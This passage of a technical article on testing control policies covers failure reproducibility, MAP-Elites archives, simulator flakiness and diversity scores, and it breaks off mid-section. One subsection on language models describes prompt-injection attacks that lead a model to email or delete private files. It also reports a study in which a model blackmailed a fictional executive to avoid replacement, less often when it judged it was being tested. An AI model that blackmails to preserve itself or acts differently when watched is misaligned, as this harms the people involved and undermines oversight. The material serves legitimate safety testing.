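Nishiyama and colleagues found no way to avoid 134 of the 511 crashes (26%). In one group of these, another car had left its course and driven straight at the tested car, so developers can reasonably give those crashes a low priority.

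But some of the 134 may still be planner errors. The tested car needs the full two seconds to stop from its top speed, so if it approached the intersection too fast, rewinding two seconds may not leave enough time to correct the mistake. Rewinding further would catch more of these errors, but it would also change more of the run, until the check amounts to letting another policy drive from the start.

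The parameter search has the opposite weakness, because it picks parameters with hindsight. In one crash, the planner braked for a car that had stopped in a corner, then accelerated and hit it because the area it monitored was too narrow. A wider area should prevent this crash but could make the car drive worse elsewhere. New parameters avoided 241 crashes, but they could differ from crash to crash, and there may be no single setting that avoids most of them.

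### Easier and harder versions of a scenario

If there is no second policy, the tester can run the same policy on an easier version of the scenario, such as one without wind. This helps show what a failure depends on. *LAST-V2X* (2026) describes a related check for safety applications in which vehicles exchange wireless messages. Before any simulation, the check warns the tester if the messages would be too old even on an undisturbed channel, because the tester could not then attribute a failure to the faults that the test adds.

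Checking whether a policy succeeds in an easier version of a scenario is a weak test of whether its failure was avoidable. If a craft lands in calm air but crashes in a hurricane that no craft could land in, a tester using this test would keep an impossible scenario. If the craft also crashes in calm air, the tester would discard a scenario that may reveal the policy's worst fault.

Success in a harder version of the scenario is better evidence that a failure is avoidable. The landing controller fails at the top of peak C, with wind 0.9 and speed 0.2, but lands safely with wind 1.0 and speed 0.3. If more wind and more speed never make landing easier, the scenario at C must be solvable. That assumption can be wrong, because a craft might need some speed to hold its course in a strong wind. The tester may find a safe landing under harder conditions in the log, without running anything new.

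### How archives collect lucky results

Testing whether a failure is repeatable requires rerunning it with new random seeds. Rerunning it with the same seed normally gives the same failure, which shows only that the simulator is consistent.

Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time in each of 1,000 scenarios. If the tester runs each scenario once, about 100 will look like failures. If the tester then reruns those 100 scenarios ten times each, each has only a 0.16% chance of failing at least five of the ten reruns, so most likely none will.

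MAP-Elites makes this worse because it tries many similar scenarios and keeps the highest single result in each cell. Suppose every scenario in a cell has a true severity of 0.4, below the failure threshold of 0.5, and chance adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest result averages 0.59 after 20 tries and 0.67 after 200. After 200 tries, a new scenario with a true severity of 0.55 has only about an 11% chance of replacing the stored result, although it is the only real failure in the cell.

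Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured this effect in searches for robot controllers, where a lucky result is an unusually good run instead of a bad one. They compared MAP-Elites with a version that only tries new random controllers instead of mutating existing ones. On three of four tasks, standard MAP-Elites overestimated its own archive by more than the random version did. For a two-legged walker, the random version's archive was even better than the standard one when they re-evaluated both. They attribute this to standard MAP-Elites testing similar controllers until one gets a lucky result.

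### Reporting the failure rate

A failure that occurs in only 10% of runs can still be serious. A craft that crashes in one landing out of ten under ordinary conditions would be unacceptable. A rule that requires at least five failures in ten repeats would discard nearly all such scenarios, as well as 38% of those in which the policy fails half the time. Reporting the failure rate and the number of repeats is better because it lets developers decide which rates are acceptable.

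The run that put the scenario on the list shouldn't count towards the failure rate. If the true rate is 10%, that run and nine repeats contain 1.9 failures on average, so counting it would make the rate appear to be 19%.

A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One failure in ten repeats is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence, while ten failures in 100 narrow the range to 5% to 18%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 29 repeats if the rate is 10% and 299 if it is 1%.

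### Failures that change cells

Random outcomes can also move a scenario from one cell to another, even if the policy fails in every run.

Suppose a cell is 0.2 wide, the average descriptor lies at its centre, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. If the descriptor is a single number, a run lands in that cell 68% of the time. With two numbers that vary independently, this falls to 47%, and with ten it falls to 2%. If the average lies at the corner of a two-dimensional cell, the figure is 23%. Doubling the cell width would raise the 47% to 91%, but would also group more distinct failures together.

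An archive can even favour unstable scenarios. Each time the search mutates one, the copy may end up in a different cell, so a few unstable scenarios can spread over much of the grid. The tester then sees many failures that seem distinct but are the same few scenarios with different random outcomes. Flageat and Cully cite earlier work that found this bias in MAP-Elites.

### Corrected archives and their scores

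To find out how much of an archive is real, researchers build a corrected archive:

1. Run every archived scenario many times with new seeds.
2. Take the average or the median of its severity and of each number in its descriptor.
3. Place the scenarios in an empty grid according to these new values, and keep the most severe one in each cell.

The table shows an invented example with four landing scenarios.

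| Scenario | Original cell | Original severity | Corrected cell | Corrected severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 0.9 | 3, 4 | 0.8 | Stays |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0.8 | 3, 4 | 0.2 | Loses to scenario 1 |
| 3 | 4, 2 | 0.6 | 4, 2 | 0.5 | Stays |
| 4 | 5, 2 | 0.7 | 4, 2 | 0.3 | Loses to scenario 3 |

The original archive has four failures in four cells and a QD-score of 3.0. The corrected archive has two failures in two cells and a QD-score of 1.3, called the corrected QD-score. The QD-score loss is the difference between the two scores as a share of the original score, here (3.0 − 1.3) / 3.0, or 57%.

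Two other scores measure how stable the descriptors are. The reproducibility score is the sum of 1 − *v*/*v*ₘₐₓ over the archive, where *v* is the variance of a scenario's descriptor over its repeats and *v*ₘₐₓ is the largest variance that any of the compared searches produced in that cell. The probability score, which is easier to interpret, adds up the share of each scenario's repeats that end in its corrected cell. If scenario 1 stays in its cell in 90% of repeats and scenario 3 in 60%, the probability score is 1.5. Both scores are sums, so they also rise when an archive has more occupied cells.

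Earlier studies had used 50 repeats per solution. Flageat and Cully compared various numbers of repeats with a reference of 16,384 and found that the error hardly shrank beyond 512. But 512 repeats for each of 1,024 cells means 524,288 runs, which would take 61 days at ten seconds per run. Flageat and Cully used these runs only to compare algorithms and didn't count them as part of the search.

They also used the median, which is a poor choice for failures. If a policy fails in 30% of runs, its median run is a pass, and the failure disappears from the corrected archive. Averaging descriptors can also mislead. If a craft lands far to the left in half its runs and far to the right in the other half, its average position is in the middle, where it never lands. Flageat and Cully acknowledge that this problem arises when outcomes fall into distinct groups. Testers can avoid much of it by reporting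 the failure rate separately and calculating the descriptor only from the failed runs, though a policy may still fail in several ways in one scenario.

### Repeating runs during the search

A tester who waits until the end to repeat runs may already have spent much of the budget on mutating lucky results. There are several ways to correct the archive during the search:

- **Fixed sampling** runs every new scenario a set number of times, often 32, and uses the average.
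- **Archive sampling** runs new scenarios only once or twice but repeats the whole archive in every generation.
- **Deep-Grid** doesn't repeat anything. It keeps several scenarios per cell and lets any newcomer replace one of them, even a more severe one, so a lucky result doesn't stay for long.

Flageat and Cully gave each method the same number of runs per generation. Fixed sampling did surprisingly badly, and on two of the four tasks it was no better than plain MAP-Elites. They suggest that it rejects unreliable solutions that the search needs in order to reach better ones. Deep-Grid was the best choice on three tasks. On the hardest task, which used a four-legged robot, archive sampling did better than Deep-Grid whenever there were enough runs to retest every solution in the archive.

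A more recent method, Extract-ME, avoids repeating everything by setting aside a quarter of each generation's runs for repeats (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025, *Extract-QD Framework*). It removes solutions from the archive at random, favouring those ranked highest in their cells, then runs them again and adds the results to their records. It then places each solution according to its updated average. Each cell also keeps up to seven reserve solutions in case its best one moves away.

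With 1,024 runs per generation, Extract-ME matched the best earlier method on every task and beat it on the four-legged robot. A second experiment added the same mechanism to an existing algorithm with only 128 runs per generation, 96 for new solutions and 32 for repeats. This improved the corrected QD-score on all three walking tasks without any extra runs.

If a tester with 5,000 runs reserves a quarter of them for repeating earlier scenarios, 3,750 are left for new ones. Running every scenario 32 times would allow only 156 scenarios. A quarter seems a sensible starting point, but the experiments searched for robot controllers, so the best share for finding failures may be different.

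### ARIA

The Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm (ARIA) is designed to make unstable solutions more reliable. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) apply it after an ordinary search has finished. For each archived solution, ARIA tests many slightly changed versions and ranks those that land in the intended cell above those that don't. It ranks versions inside the cell by quality and those outside by their distance from the cell's centre. It then moves the solution towards the best-ranked versions and repeats the process up to 100 times. Finally, it fills the empty cells in the same way, starting from a neighbouring cell each time.

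The table gives median corrected QD-scores and probability scores for two walking robots. The grid has 1,024 cells, so the maximum for either score is 1,024. Every method could use as many runs as ARIA.

| Method | Four-legged, QD-score | Four-legged, probability score | Two-legged, QD-score | Two-legged, probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 118 | 13 | 67 | 20 |
| Fixed sampling | 307 | 33 | 169 | 124 |
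| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 766 | 454 | 81 | 562 |
| ARIA, starting from one good controller | 581 | 280 | 248 | 467 |

On every task, ARIA filled at least 50% more cells than the corrected MAP-Elites archive it started from. The low probability scores of MAP-Elites show that its descriptors are unreliable when outcomes vary. But reliable solutions aren't necessarily good. On the two-legged robot, ARIA starting from a MAP-Elites archive had a much higher probability score than fixed sampling (562 against 124), but its QD-score was only about half as high.

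The method needs a very large number of simulated runs. For the four-legged robot, each step takes 4,096 runs, so 100 steps take about 410,000 runs per cell, and Grillotti and colleagues report up to 430 million for the whole archive. This took ten hours on a GPU that simulates thousands of robots at once. A simulator that handles one run at a time, at ten seconds each, would need 47 days for a single cell.

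ARIA also changes the solutions it improves. If a tester used it to turn a scenario that fails in 10% of runs into one that fails in 90%, developers would have a much better test case for debugging. But the 90% rate wouldn't measure how often the original scenario fails.

### Trading severity for reproducibility

Sometimes a tester has to choose between a very severe failure that varies from run to run and a milder one that is consistent. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, let the user set this preference with two numbers. A gain of *δ*ᵣ in reproducibility makes up for a loss of *δ*ₛ in severity (or in performance, in their own experiments). In their comparison rule, a new scenario replaces the old one if any of these conditions holds:

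- It is more severe by at least *δ*ₛ.
- It is at least as severe and at least as reproducible.
- It is less severe by at most *δ*ₛ, but more reproducible by at least *δ*ᵣ.

Suppose the archived failure has a severity of 0.90 and its descriptor has a standard deviation of 0.30, while a new one has 0.82 and 0.10. With both numbers set to 0.1, the new failure replaces the old one. If the tester lowers *δ*ₛ to 0.05, the old one stays.

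On a two-legged robot, the methods that used such preferences had higher corrected QD-scores than earlier methods with the same sampling scheme. On a six-legged robot, only those with fixed sampling did, while those with archive sampling scored about the same as plain archive sampling. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues hadn't designed the methods to raise this score, and they think the more reproducible solutions serve as useful stepping stones. One version keeps several trade-offs in each cell, so the user can choose among them later instead of setting a preference in advance. But it runs each solution 32 times, so the 16,384 runs in a generation test only 512 new solutions.

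In safety testing, weighting reproducibility too heavily can filter out the failures that matter most, such as a violent crash that happens once in 50 landings. It is safer to list rare and severe failures separately than to rank them against consistent ones.

### A budget for repeat runs

Most testers can't repeat every scenario 512 times, so it helps to repeat runs in stages. For a list of 100 failures, running a second policy once on each scenario takes 100 runs, and repeating each scenario ten times with the original policy takes another 1,000. A scenario that fails in half of all runs will almost certainly fail at least once in ten repeats. One that fails in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of passing all ten, so the tester should mark scenarios that pass every repeat as unconfirmed instead of deleting them.

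If the remaining failures seem to form eight modes, the tester can pick one scenario from each and repeat it another 90 times, for 720 more runs. The whole check then takes 1,820 runs, or about five hours, compared with almost six days for 512 repeats of all 100 scenarios. If the tester picked those eight scenarios because they failed often in the first ten runs, the tester should calculate each failure rate from that scenario's 90 new runs alone.

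## Checking failures in a more realistic setting

Rerunning a failure in the simulator that produced it can't reveal errors in the simulator. If the simulator makes wet tarmac too slippery, a car will skid off the same bend every time, although a real car might stay on the road. Testers therefore replay failures in a more realistic setting, such as a more detailed simulator, a physical vehicle or, for a language model, the product that contains it. Most studies measure only whether the policy still fails in the replay, but the replay can also show whether failures that differed in the search still differ.

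### Replaying and regrouping the archive

To check both, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the archive. Save every scenario with its descriptor and group, and fix the number of runs and the grouping rule before seeing any new results.
2. Translate each scenario into the new setting and run it several times. Add a sample of scenarios that the policy passed during the search.
3. Apply the oracle to the new runs, and calculate new descriptors from the runs that fail.
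4. Group the failures by their new descriptors without using the old labels.
5. Compare the two groupings.

The passing scenarios give a baseline failure rate for the new setting. If the policy fails 60% of them, it means little that 60% of the archived failures still occur.

Suppose a search in a simple simulator found 12 failures of the landing controller in six groups of two. The tester replays them in a simulator with noisy sensors and an engine that responds with a delay.

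| Failures | Group in the search | In the new setting | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late braking | Hits the pad too fast | I |
| 2 | Late braking | Tips over while braking | II |
| 3, 4 | Swinging | Slides off the downwind edge | III |
| 5 | Drifting | Slides off the downwind edge | III |
| 6 | Drifting | Lands safely | None |
| 7, 8 | Tilting | Lands on one leg | IV |
| 9, 10 | Bouncing | Lands safely | None |
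| 11, 12 | Hovering | Runs out of fuel | V |

Nine of the 12 failures still occur, and they form five groups. Swinging and drifting have merged, and late braking has split in two. The nine failures came from five of the original groups, so a tester who kept the old labels would get the same count despite these changes.

To put a number on the change, the tester can look at pairs. The nine remaining failures form 36 pairs. The search put four of these pairs in the same group, the replay puts five in the same group, and three pairs are together both times. Another 30 are apart both times, so the groupings agree on 33 of 36 pairs, or 92%. This share is called the Rand index. It is high here mainly because most pairs are apart in any grouping with so many small groups. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

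(*n* − *E*) / (*m* − *E*),

where *n* is the number of pairs that are together both times, *m* is the average number together in each grouping, and *E* is the number expected by chance. Here *E* = 4 × 5 / 36 = 0.56, so the index is (3 − 0.56) / (4.5 − 0.56) = 0.62. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. With only nine failures, the index is rough. If failure 5 had formed its own group, the index would have been 0.84.

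Some of the change may also be noise. To check, the tester can rerun the failures in the original simulator and regroup them. If the index is about 0.6 there too, the new setting may have had no effect.

### Why failures vanish, merge or split

The two bouncing failures may have vanished because the simple simulator modelled the landing legs badly. But a failure can also vanish by chance if the policy now fails in only some runs.

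The failing region may also have moved. On the landing map, the failing disc around peak C has a radius of only 0.025. If the new simulator shifts that peak by 0.06, every archived failure from C will pass, although the fault is still there. So it is worth trying a few nearby scenarios before discarding a failure.

When two groups merge, they may have had a common cause that led to two kinds of failure in the simple simulator. That is plausible for swinging and drifting, since both can come from poor wind correction. But the new setting may also have added a problem that hides the difference between the groups. If the sensors lag so badly that the craft always misses the pad, many unrelated failures will end the same way. Poorer measurements can also hide the difference, for instance if a physical test records where the craft landed but not how it tilted on the way down.

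A group can split because the new setting includes something that the old one left out. An engine delay might make one late-braking craft hit the pad and another tip over. Both failures could still have the same cause, which a tester can check by changing the braking and seeing whether both disappear. A split can also be random if the new simulator gives different results for the same scenario.

### Simulators that disagree with themselves

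Driving simulators often produce different results when a test is repeated, even when nobody has changed the scenario or the driving system. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA. They counted two runs as the same behaviour if the car broke each safety rule the same number of times in both. Behaviour varied between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of those showed at least three different behaviours.

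In one scenario, another car was supposed to cut in. In some runs it got ahead of the tested car first and caused a severe crash. In others it stayed behind and caused a milder crash, from which the tested car recovered. A tester who ran the scenario once before and once after changing a setting could easily mistake this variation between runs for an effect of the new setting.

In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs began to differ within the first three observations, so most of the variation seems to start when CARLA sets up the scene. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios had varying outcomes. But the driving system and the scenarios were also different, so this isn't a direct comparison of the simulators.

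Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two kinds of flakiness. A test is hard flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others. Soft flakiness is the difference between a test's highest and lowest severity scores over repeated runs, so a test's score can vary a lot even if it passes every time. Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, between 1% and 74% of tests were hard flaky, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. The combination that tested only lane-keeping had the fewest. Running each random test several times and keeping the worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once.

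Some of these failures looked realistic, such as a car that narrowly missed a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. In a different scenario, the car left the road for no apparent reason in one run and crashed into a building. Failures like that may be due more to the simulator than to the policy, and a replay in a detailed simulator can add them to the list of failures.

Test results can also vary between runs for other robots. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes for a simulated wheeled robot, including rounding errors, image processing and communication delays. Each replayed scenario therefore needs repeated runs in the new setting as well, to measure its failure rate.

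### Replaying failures in a second simulator

Even a stable simulator may give different results from another one. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers of pedestrians, in two commercial simulators. PreScan focuses on physics and mechanics, and Pro-SiVIC focuses on accurate sensors. A search in each simulator found 400 scenarios in which the car came dangerously close to a pedestrian. A scenario counted as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. Each scenario was then rerun in the other simulator.

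| Simulator used for the search | Unsafe scenarios | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Safe scenarios that became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34.1%) | 38 of 171 (22.2%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (89.8%) | 0 of 164 |

A failure in Pro-SiVIC strongly predicted a failure in PreScan. But a scenario that was unsafe in PreScan was only somewhat more likely to be unsafe in Pro-SiVIC than one that was safe in PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were safe because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

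The conditions that best predicted a failure also differed between the simulators, according to a decision tree trained on the results from each. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 failures involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the best predictors for most failures were the direction and speed of the pedestrian. The only condition that held in both was that PeVi always failed when the car drove at 72 km/h or more. A developer who used only PreScan would probably have concentrated on fast cars and missed the role of the pedestrian. But each tree was trained on scenarios from a separate search, so the trees don't show whether the same failures would have formed different groups.

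The gap can be even larger between a fast, simple simulator and a detailed one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, using two driving systems. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, mostly because the car passed in both. It failed in both in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

The paper is inconsistent about how the two simulators most often disagree. According to the text, the fast simulator mostly misses failures that occur in the detailed one, but the reported precision and recall imply that it more often produces failures that don't occur there. Either way, at most about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other.

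An archive from the fast simulator can therefore be almost useless. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches that used only the fast simulator ran about 612 tests each, and the detailed simulator confirmed none of their failures. Searches that used only the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

SimFusion trains a classifier to predict whether the fast and detailed simulators will agree on a scenario, and uses the fast one only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8. In the same amount of time, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures on average as searching only in the detailed simulator. But when Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed for one task and 16% for another, so a tester who replays only the archived failures would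 miss these.

They also grouped confirmed failures by what happened in the runs, such as the smallest distance to another road user and the hardest braking. In an emergency-braking task, SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. But SimFusion also found more than three times as many failures, which by itself would help it reach more groups. Its failures were also less evenly spread.

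### Searching in two simulators at once

A search can run every scenario in two simulators from the start, instead of replaying failures at the end. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) does this for lane-keeping systems with a tool called MultiSim. Each scenario is a road shape, and severity is how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. The search looks for roads that have high, similar severity in both simulators and differ in shape from earlier roads.

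Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco tested three driving systems with pairs drawn from three simulators. They sorted the failures into cells by the number of turns and the sharpest curve, took three failures from each cell, and ran each five times in a simulator that the search hadn't used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five runs. This rule is strict, since a failure that occurs in 90% of runs would pass only 59% of the time.

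On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. But failures from a single-simulator search had to pass the test in both remaining simulators, while MultiSim's had to pass it in only one. If 69% of failures passed in each simulator, and the results were independent, about 48% would pass in both. The extra check alone could therefore explain almost the whole gap, though the simulators' results are probably related, which would make its effect smaller.

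A fairer comparison is with digital siblings, an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results. Its failures were also checked in only one further simulator, and 65% were valid. The best pair of simulators depended on the driving system. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of MultiSim's failures were valid for one system but only 25% for another.

These percentages measure only how many failures survive in the new simulator. The cells depend on the road's shape, so a failure stays in its cell whatever the car does, and it can't merge with another or split from it. SimFusion measures variety after the transfer, but not whether the same failures were grouped differently in the fast simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* makes a similar comparison, of explanations, but uses different sets of scenarios. None of the three compares groupings of the same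 failures before and after the change of simulator, so the evidence that failures vanish is much stronger than the evidence on how often they merge or split.

### Physical tests and the transferability approach

Agreement between two simulators doesn't prove that a failure is real, because both may leave out the same thing. There is less evidence from physical vehicles. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which introduced digital siblings, found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone. But those were failures of a digital twin, a simulation made to match a particular small physical car. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated drives, cites earlier work in which drones behaved differently in simulated and real tests.

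Evolutionary robotics has dealt with this problem for longer. A search may find a walking controller that exploits an error in the simulated physics and makes the real robot fall over. In the early 2010s, Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed the transferability approach, which makes matching reality one of the goals of the search. It works roughly as follows:

1. Test a few controllers on the real robot and measure how much their behaviour differs from the simulation.
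2. Train a surrogate to predict this difference for other controllers.
3. Search in simulation for controllers that perform well and have a small predicted difference.
4. Occasionally test another controller on the robot and update the surrogate.

In experiments with a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, about ten physical tests were enough to find controllers that worked well in reality.

To apply this to failures, a tester would look for scenarios with high severity and a small predicted difference. If the difference is a distance between descriptors, it also says something about distinctness. Suppose two failures are a distance *D* apart in simulation, and their descriptors move by *e*₁ and *e*₂ in reality. Then their distance in reality is at least

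*D* − *e*₁ − *e*₂.

Two failures that are 0.5 apart will therefore be at least 0.3 apart if each moves by 0.1. If each moves by 0.3, the formula guarantees no separation, and they may merge. The guarantee requires measured differences, but a surrogate only estimates them.

The approach favours scenarios where the simulator is accurate, so it may avoid conditions such as heavy rain, where the simulator is poor and the policy may fail in ways nobody has seen yet. Testers could reserve some physical tests for scenarios with a large predicted difference.

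### Tests that challenge several policies

The setting can also stay the same while the policy changes, as when developers retrain it. An archive made for one policy may be of little use for the next. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore select tests that many policies fail. They run each candidate on a set of *m* policies and give it a difficulty score:

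difficulty = number of policies that fail / *m*, or 0 if all of them fail.

With 15 policies, a test that 14 of them fail scores 0.93, but a test that all 15 fail scores zero because it may be impossible to pass.

The researchers trained more than 100 policies for each of four simple video games. Each test was a game position, and a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. They measured how often the selected tests made 20 other policies of similar strength fail. Tests selected with one policy made about 25% of the other policies fail in Breakout and about 88% in Space Invaders. Selecting from the same candidates with 15 policies instead of one raised the failure rate by 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game and on how the candidates were produced. Each extra policy takes as much computation as the last but makes the tests harder by a smaller amount, so a small set of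 policies may be enough.

To keep the tests varied, Betten and colleagues selected them using a grid like the one in MAP-Elites. One axis measures how much the policies' runs differ, and the other measures how confident the policies are at the start. In Space Invaders, the tests selected with the grid led to about 31 different game states per test, compared with 2.3 for the 2,500 hardest tests. In Breakout, the grid led to slightly fewer states than selecting the hardest tests.

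In Asterix, a single policy accounted for 91% of passes on the 2,500 hardest tests. Many of these tests may therefore have exploited the same weakness, which that policy did not have. On the tests from the grid, passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

A failure that many policies share is more likely to come from the task or the training method than from an accident in one network, so it is a useful test for the next version. But these experiments compare how varied two sets of tests are. They don't test whether two failures that differed for one policy still differ for another.

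### Re-testing prompts in a deployed system

For a language model, the search usually sends it a prompt directly and scores its reply. In a product, the model may also have a system prompt, earlier messages, a filter on its answers and tools such as a web browser. Any of these can stop an attack or make a new one possible. A system prompt alone can make attacks succeed much less often, as it did in Rainbow Teaming.

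The tester can keep the prompts fixed and add the changes one at a time to see which one makes a failure disappear. The first step is to sample each prompt repeatedly, with the same randomness settings as the product, and have a second judge or human raters score the answers. After that, the tester adds the system prompt and filters, followed by the tools, in a copy of the product with fake accounts and data.

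When the model can use tools, the descriptor should record what the model did as well as what it wrote. Suppose one prompt uses role play and another hides an instruction in a document, and both lead the model to email the same private file. A grid of styles counts these as different attacks, but grouping by action counts them as one failure. A single prompt can also produce two failures, for example if the model deletes the file in some runs and emails it in others. The model may also refuse in its written answer after it has already sent the email, so the oracle has to check the mailbox and the files.

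Testing a newer version of the model requires both replaying the old prompts and searching for new ones, because the model may resist the old prompts and still fail on new ones, as Llama 2-chat did after fine-tuning.

A failure can also disappear because the model recognises that it is being tested. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, an older model, Claude Opus 4, had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

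The gap is large, but the model itself classified the runs as real or as tests, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. Keeping the task the same and changing only the clues that suggest a test, such as obviously invented names or an empty inbox, would give stronger evidence. If a failure appears only without those clues, the tester should keep it on the list, because real use lacks them too.

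## Counting distinct failures and comparing search methods

Papers on policy testing often end with a table showing that one tool found more kinds of failure than the others. These counts depend on how the researchers grouped the failures, how many failures each tool contributed, and whether the tools had equal numbers of runs or equal time.

### Cluster counts and entropy

For control policies, researchers often count kinds of failure by clustering the failing runs. *The Pursuit of Diversity* does it roughly as follows:

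1. Write each run as a list of numbers, such as the vehicle's position at every step. Add zeros to the shorter lists until all are equally long.
2. Compress the lists with principal component analysis.
3. Choose a number of clusters, *k*, and run K-means. This places *k* centres, assigns each run to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its runs, and repeats until nothing changes.
4. Score the clusters, try other values of *k*, and choose one.

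The score is the silhouette. For a single run, let *a* be its average distance to the other runs in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the runs in the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A value near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart. A run alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The score for a value of *k* is the average over all runs.

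In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella start with two clusters and accept a higher number only if its silhouette score is at least 20% above the best so far, so that random fluctuations don't add clusters. The rule can never return one cluster, because the score is defined only for two or more. The score also can't exceed 1, so if two clusters score above 1/1.2 (about 0.83), the rule returns two however many groups there are.

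The added zeros can also separate runs that fail in the same way. If a craft fails the same way after 50 steps in one run and 200 in another, the first run's list has 150 added zeros, and K-means may put the two runs in different clusters.

A cluster count treats a cluster with one failure like a cluster with 500. Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread. If a share *p*ᵢ of them lies in cluster *i*, the normalised entropy is

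*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *k*,

which is 0 if all failures are in one cluster and 1 if every cluster has the same number.

Biagiola and Tonella cluster the failures from all methods together, so that every method is compared on the same clusters. On the parking policy, one version of their search found 27 failures on average but the entropy of the failing scenarios was only 2%, while another version found 13 with an entropy of 93%. In driving, a version that found 42 failures had an entropy of 98% for the scenarios but only 13% for the car's behaviour, so very different tracks led to similar failures.

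### Nearest neighbours and the Vendi score

Average nearest-neighbour distance can be computed without clustering the failures, but it shrinks as the number of failures grows, so it allows a fair comparison only between sets of equal size.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns similarities into an effective number of different items. The tester chooses a function that gives each pair of failures a similarity from 0 to 1 and puts the values for all *n* failures in a table **K**. As *VendiRL* (2025) sets out, the score is

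exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of **K**/*n*, which always add up to 1. If all failures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. Four failures that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs, give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. If all *n* failures are completely different, the score is *n*.

### Four scores on one small data set

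Suppose three searches each find six failures of the landing controller, and the descriptor is the touchdown position in metres. The failures at 0, 10 and 50 metres each have a different cause, and those between 20 and 30 metres all share one cause. For the Vendi score, let the similarity of two failures be exp(−distance/10), so that failures 10 metres apart have a similarity of 0.37.

| Measure | Search X: 0, 0, 10, 10, 50, 50 | Search Y: 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 50 | Search Z: 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 |
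|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Clusters under the 20% rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy across those clusters | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Average nearest-neighbour distance | 0 m | 8.3 m | 2 m |
| Vendi score | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The cluster count doesn't distinguish the searches, and each of the other measures ranks a different search first. For X, the silhouette is 0.90 with two clusters and a perfect 1.00 with three, but the rule still returns two because the increase is only 11%. Z scores best on entropy because K-means splits its single kind of failure into equal halves. Y scores best on nearest-neighbour distance because one of its failures is far from the others, while X scores zero because each of its failures has an exact copy.

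X has the highest Vendi score only at this scale. If the similarity is exp(−distance) instead, Z scores 5.9 and X scores 3.0. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores of different orders, modelled on the Hill numbers that ecologists use to count species. Higher orders give less weight to rare items. At the highest order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and Y's score falls from 2.3 to 1.4. A low order seems better for a safety test because the rare failure may be the important one.

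In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of groups, how evenly the items filled them, and how far apart the groups were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to only one of the three. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for the best measure, graph entropy, 0.82 for average nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. The average distance between all pairs, a popular measure, did worse, and they advise against it. All the sets were the same size, so the comparison avoided the main problem with nearest-neighbour distance, its sensitivity to set size. The tests used simulated points and text, so the ranking may differ for runs of a policy.

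### Estimating how many groups remain unseen

All these measures describe only the failures already found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species in a sample, and one of their tools is the Chao1 estimate, which Anne Chao proposed in 1984:

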